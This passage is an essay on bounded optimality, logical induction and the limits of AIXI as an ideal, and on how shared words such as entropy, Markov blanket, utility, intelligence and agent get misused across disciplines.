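One can change an ideal that ignores computation instead of approximating it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian point out that a perfectly rational agent would have to maximise expected utility at every instant, although working out the best action takes time. It isn't enough for a program to find the right action eventually, and they give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best sequence of calculations before each move doesn't solve the problem either, since that choice also takes time and may be harder than choosing the move.

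They therefore apply the standard to the program. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program achieves at least as much expected utility in the agent's environment as any other program its machine can run. This definition automatically accounts for time spent thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

Suppose letters reach a sorting machine once per second. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes 2 seconds per letter, so it handles only every other letter and sorts 49.5% of the total. A hasty program takes 0.8 seconds and sorts 90%. The hasty one is better on this machine, but on a machine 2.5 times as fast, the careful one keeps up and sorts 99%. Under perfect rationality, the machine's speed wouldn't matter.

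A limit on memory can also change how players act in the equilibrium of a game. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players with unlimited computational power defect in every round in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that there is an equilibrium in which players essentially cooperate if they are simple machines whose number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

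The standard is achievable by definition, since some program must be the best one the machine can run. But the designer still has to find it, and trying every 100-bit program would be as hopeless for the designer as it is for AIXItl. The designer also has to specify the environment. Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines and proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, for more complex cases. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

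The weaker standard makes it possible to build programs that cope with unknown deadlines. For example, a program can work for one second, then start again with a limit of two seconds, then four, then eight. If someone interrupts it just before 15 seconds have passed, its longest finished run is the four-second one. A machine four times as fast makes up for this loss whenever the interruption comes, but a user without one still gets the worse result.

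A program can also save work by storing results for later. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) criticises the ideal AIXI policy for leaving this out, and studies agents whose stored programs, learned parameters and unfinished calculations change as they work. It counts reading observations, choosing what to calculate and updating beliefs as part of the agent's work.

### Prices for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it doesn't allow an agent that hasn't finished a long calculation to be 90% sure of the result. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a way to assign such probabilities. As Levine describes it, a logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement every day, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The price serves as the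 inductor's probability that the statement is true. By definition, no polynomial-time trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit by trading at these prices.

Suppose 90% of the programs in a long list print 1 and the rest print 0, with no pattern that a fast trader can find. If the inductor kept pricing "this program prints 1" at 0.5, a trader could buy each statement, gain 0.4 on average, and reinvest as the results arrived. No such trader may profit without limit, so the prices must approach 0.9. An agent can use such prices to estimate whether an opponent's program will cooperate before it finds a proof either way.

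Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists, which is possible because the traders it must withstand are limited to polynomial time. Their program combines more and more of these traders, with limited budgets, and searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. This makes it far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also covers only the long run. The price of a given statement eventually settles, but there is no general deadline by which it must be reasonable, and a trader can make a large profit at first as long as it is finite.

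### Can an incomputable ideal still guide theory?

Genewein and colleagues value AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence, but admit that a significant gap remains between the theory and current practice. They defend it by comparing it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine.

The comparison between AIXI and a thermodynamic limit holds only in part. Engineers can calculate the thermodynamic limit. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so an engine that manages 35% has reached 70% of the limit. Nobody can calculate AIXI's universal intelligence, or that of a system being compared with it, so the bound doesn't show how much the system could improve.

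Incomputable quantities can still appear in useful theorems. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's ideal predictor, on which AIXI is based, makes at most E plus a multiple of √E. This shows that a preference for simple hypotheses is enough, in principle, to learn any computable pattern. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that no procedure, even a random one, can reliably create a string that shares a lot of algorithmic information with a given string when starting with no information about it. Using this result doesn't require calculating the shared information.

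Impossibility results are the most useful kind, because a task that is impossible with unlimited computation is also impossible with less. Positive results don't carry over in the same way. AIXI's ability to learn an environment is no evidence that any program of reasonable size can, and Neyman's theorem shows that predictions about how unlimited players will behave can also fail for limited ones. Russell and Subramanian suspected, though they said they had no proof, that designs that eventually reach the ideal answer may be poor starting points for finding the best program for a real machine. For example, the obvious way to speed up AIXItl is to run fewer programs, but the theory offers little basis for choosing which ones to skip.

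## What goes wrong when disciplines share a word but not its definition?

Computer scientists use "complexity" for the time or memory an algorithm needs, and some also use it for the number of layers in a neural network. This double use seems fairly harmless, because nobody takes a theorem about running time as evidence about layers. Chen expects such double uses to cause misunderstandings, but where one is likely, a subscript is enough to prevent it, as with Carnap's probability₁ and probability₂.

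A more serious problem is equivocation, where someone proves or measures something about one quantity and then draws a conclusion about another quantity with the same name. Replacing the word with its definition throughout the argument usually reveals the error. If a step then fails, someone has to supply evidence that links the two quantities, and giving them different subscripts doesn't provide that evidence.

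### Entropy in messages and in gases

Physicists had used the word "entropy" for about eighty years before information theory borrowed it. In thermodynamics, a body that slowly absorbs a little heat Q at temperature T gains Q/T of entropy, measured in joules per kelvin. Statistical physicists later explained this quantity with the formula

S = −k Σ p ln p,

where each p is the probability of one exact arrangement of the body's molecules and k is a constant of about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Shannon's formula has the same form, but its probabilities can belong to anything, such as letters, coin tosses or thermostat readings.

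Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy are proportional only if the random variable is the exact arrangement of the molecules. One bit then corresponds to k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Overwriting a gigabyte of zeros on a memory chip with random bits raises the Shannon entropy of the stored data from 0 to 8 billion bits. Even if all of these bits counted towards the chip's thermodynamic entropy, they would add only as much as warming one gram of silicon by a thirty-billionth of a degree.

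According to the second law of thermodynamics, the physical entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. A consultant who argues that a firm's records must become less predictable every year, because entropy always increases, is confusing physical entropy with Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty about the records. A clerk can reduce that uncertainty by sorting them. The clerk gives off heat while working, so physical entropy still rises, as the second law requires.

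Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, complained that publicity was drawing biologists, psychologists, economists and others to apply information theory to their own problems. He warned them against relying on "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy". He argued that the core of the theory is a branch of mathematics, with results aimed in a very specific direction. Whether a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, for example, is an experimental question that researchers have to test in many situations. Shannon still expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields, and he also told his own colleagues to publish fewer and better papers. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged more harshly that most papers published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work.

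Some results do connect bits with energy. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, which Djordjevic puts at about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Djordjevic also cites a proof that a driven system wastes at least a certain amount of work for every stored bit that doesn't help it predict. Both results avoid equivocation because their premises include a physical description of the memory, which the consultant's argument lacks. Using separate symbols and units, and naming the random variable each time, would make the missing premise easier to notice.

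### Markov blankets and cell membranes

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for working with Bayesian networks. A variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. The blanket contains the variables it directly depends on, the variables that directly depend on it, and any other variables those dependents directly depend on.

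In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) adapt Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause motion, and motion or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Anyone who knows the state of both can ignore burglars, cats and Gloria when predicting whether he will call.

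The blanket of motion consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it could also explain the alarm. Suppose motion and surges each occur on 10% of nights, independently, and either one always sets off the alarm. When the alarm sounds, the probability of motion is 53%, but if we also know there was a surge, it is 10%.

Nothing in this example physically surrounds anything else. The blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller added the state of John's phone battery to the network, that state would belong to the blanket of his call.

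The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others who work with the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, also use the term "Markov blanket", for the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Their blankets consist of sensory states, through which the world affects the organism, and active states, through which the organism affects the world.

An influential argument for this use came from a simulation Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a thick fluid and affected one another at short range, both mechanically and electrochemically, although a third of them could not affect others electrochemically. After the particles formed a blob, Friston drew a network showing which ones affected which electrochemically. He used an algorithm to pick the eight most densely connected as the inside and applied Pearl's rule to find their blanket. On a plot, the blanket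 particles surrounded the inner ones like a cell membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since densely packed particles with short-range forces mostly affect their neighbours. They also question some of Friston's choices. He counted electrochemical influences but not mechanical ones, and a different threshold for counting an influence would have produced a very different network. Their main objection is that he treated a feature of the network as a part of the soup, which they call a reification fallacy. They compare it to confusing the contour lines on a map with the mountains and rivers.

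Pearl's mathematics guarantees only that once a variable's Markov blanket is known, the rest of the model doesn't help predict that variable. The burglary variable has a blanket, consisting of motion and the cat, so having one doesn't distinguish an organism from anything else. Yet philosophers have used blankets to argue about where the mind ends. Jakob Hohwy, for example, proposed defining internalism as the view that all perceptual and cognitive processing happens within the Markov blanket. The answer to this old dispute then depends on how someone drew the network, even though it appears to be mathematical.

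Bruineberg and colleagues propose separate names, "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets". They accept that someone might argue for physical blankets, but think the argument would need further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't provide. Friston and colleagues have since stated some of their assumptions explicitly.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) welcomes the distinction between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real, but argues that it is too sharp because the two lie on a continuum. Seth and his colleagues have a point when a network comes from experiments. If someone changes the variables one at a time and records what else changes, the network represents testable claims about the system, and a blanket in it is some evidence of a boundary. The philosopher Andy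 Clark took a similar view in 2017, but added that a system can have several such boundaries at once, and that they can move. Someone still has to say which of them is the edge of the organism or the mind. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling the dispute over internalism.

### Does a higher utility mean a better life?

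Decision theorists use utilities to summarise how much someone prefers each outcome, whatever their reasons, while Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians connected utility with pleasure and the absence of pain. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, describe someone who likes exercise but hates getting wet, and has to decide whether to walk to campus when it will probably rain. If she walks to keep a lonely friend company, her preferences give walking a high utility in the decision theorists' sense, even if she gets soaked and hates every minute.

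Preferences and welfare can also differ when people consider only themselves. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people did this again but kept the hand in for an extra half-minute while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. About two-thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. If utility is defined by what people choose, the longer trial had the higher utility for them, but it was worse for them by any measure that adds up how they felt at each moment.

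The best-known dispute of this kind is about a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person and an impartial planner have preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent preferences between gambles and need not measure welfare.

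Suppose two people dislike risk so much that each ranks gambles by the expected square root of their own welfare. Each person's utility is then the square root of their welfare, and the planner gives the two utilities equal weight.

| Option | Welfare of each person | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 and 36 | 72 | 12 |

Harsanyi's planner chooses the equal option, but someone who wants the most total welfare chooses the unequal one. A defender of Harsanyi can rule out this example by adding the premise that rational people are never cautious about welfare itself. The premise may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it. In 1997, Kahneman and two colleagues suggested the labels "decision utility" and "experienced utility", which make it easier to see where an argument needs such a premise.

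### Test scores for people and machines

Psychologists and AI researchers usually mean different things by "general intelligence". Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, explain that psychologists use it for a pattern in the differences between people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called g. Because g describes differences between people, psychologists can't find it by testing only one person. AI researchers usually call a single system generally intelligent if it matches human ability or copes with a wide range of tasks.

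If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.5 in people, someone two standard deviations above average on one test will, on average, be one standard deviation above average on the other. The correlation doesn't support the same prediction about a language model that does well on an IQ test or a bar exam. Psychologists measured it in people, most of whom had not practised the test, so it provides no evidence about a system that has trained on similar questions.

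Practice can break the link even in people. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. After about 250 hours of practice, two students could repeat 68 and 82 digits, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. In a different study, people who trained on digits got no better at remembering letters.

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition of artificial intelligence substitutes an artificial system for the person and computational algorithms for those processes. They class success on familiar material as achievement, or as expertise if the performance is exceptional. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition for not requiring novel goals. By their own definition, a lookup table that scored well on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence would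 show little intelligence.

Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown more achievement and expertise than intelligence. This may not apply to newer systems, since it predates tests such as ARC-AGI-3, whose designers try to make every game unfamiliar. The distinction still matters for interpreting a score, but applying it requires knowing what a system has seen in training, which outsiders often can't check.

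They also recommend a field of "AI metrics", with the same standards of reliability and validity as psychological testing, and suggest defining artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems share across tasks. This definition would match g, but it would no longer answer the question most AI researchers are asking. If every system improved by the same amount on every task, neither the correlations between tasks nor the shared variance would change.

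### What counts as an "agent"?

Formal criteria for agency already differ on whether a thermostat is an agent, and people who build language models use the word even more loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two papers from a leading AI conference. One paper's agents are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other's are programs that learn by reinforcement to play games such as hide-and-seek. Anthropic uses the word for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software company LangChain applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow (which step comes next).

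When disciplines define a word differently, readers can misapply theorems that use it. Richens and Everitt's theorem that agents have a causal model of their environment applies only to systems that adapt almost perfectly to a wide range of changes. Someone might apply it to a flight-booking program because the program's makers call it an agent, but that label isn't evidence that the program adapts this well.

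Adlam and colleagues' result also covers a narrower class of agents than their title might suggest. They argue that a purely quantum system can't be an agent, because an agent must build a model of its world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably take the best one. Building the model and comparing actions both require copying information, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. The argument doesn't cover a thermostat, which compares no actions but still counts as a simple agent in a standard AI textbook. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that there are other concepts of agency.

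Bent is more concerned about evaluation and policy. Developers of rival benchmarks build in different assumptions about what an agent is, so the benchmarks' results are hard to compare or reproduce. People in public policy have already cited one advocacy group's definition, and Bent fears that they will base rules on obsolete or incomplete definitions.

Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Bent rates systems that meet these conditions as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, goal complexity, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is at the threshold level for goal complexity and the intermediate level for autonomy.

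The proposal is not entirely consistent. Learning is not one of the minimum conditions, yet Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they can't learn. Bent also accepts the vacuum cleaner, even though it can't improve with experience.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, propose different terms. They call a system "agential" if it is fully autonomous and produces and maintains itself, which arguably only organisms do at present. An "agentic" system appears to pursue goals by itself, and they put systems built on language models in this class. They think words such as "belief" and "planning" hide what these models actually do, which is transform large arrays of numbers. That description is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the models are agents, since one can also describe a brain entirely in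 terms of chemistry.

Their terms also create a new ambiguity. Bent uses "agentic" for systems that really have the properties of an agent, while Gardner and Baulin use it for systems that only seem to. If both proposals caught on, readers would need to know which definition a researcher was using to tell whether calling a product "highly agentic" was praise or a reservation.

### One definition or several?

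A chemist predicting a reaction needs entropy in joules per kelvin, and an engineer designing a telephone line needs it in bits. A common definition would be useless to at least one of them. The same is true of "agent". Bent's conditions exclude ordinary thermostats and lookup tables, but the standard formal model includes both, which makes its theorems more general. Some biologists go further. Michael Levin has argued that even a memory can count as an agent if it maintains itself despite attempts to suppress it. That idea could be useful in biology but would be a poor basis for a law about software.

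People can't compare results without some agreement on definitions. Suppose a survey finds that three of a company's ten products are agents by Bent's conditions, and the next year's survey finds eight by LangChain's definition. The number may have risen only because the definition changed. Chen similarly wants "intelligent" to mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he", because otherwise nobody can use the word to compare people with machines. Gignac and Szodorai add that inconsistent definitions split up research and make it harder for psychologists and computer scientists to work together.

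The case for a standard definition is therefore strongest when someone has to make a single comparison or write a single rule. A regulator needs one definition of "agent" for each law, but it doesn't have to be the one that theorists use in their proofs. For research, it may be enough to standardise what people report. Bent recommends that researchers state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree, and that benchmark developers state which ones they measure. Readers could then tell whether two results concern the same thing, even if researchers never agree on what an agent is.

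This works only if the reported terms have agreed measures, and Bent acknowledges that the five dimensions don't have them yet. Until they do, two laboratories could both report that a robot has "intermediate autonomy" and mean different things by "intermediate".
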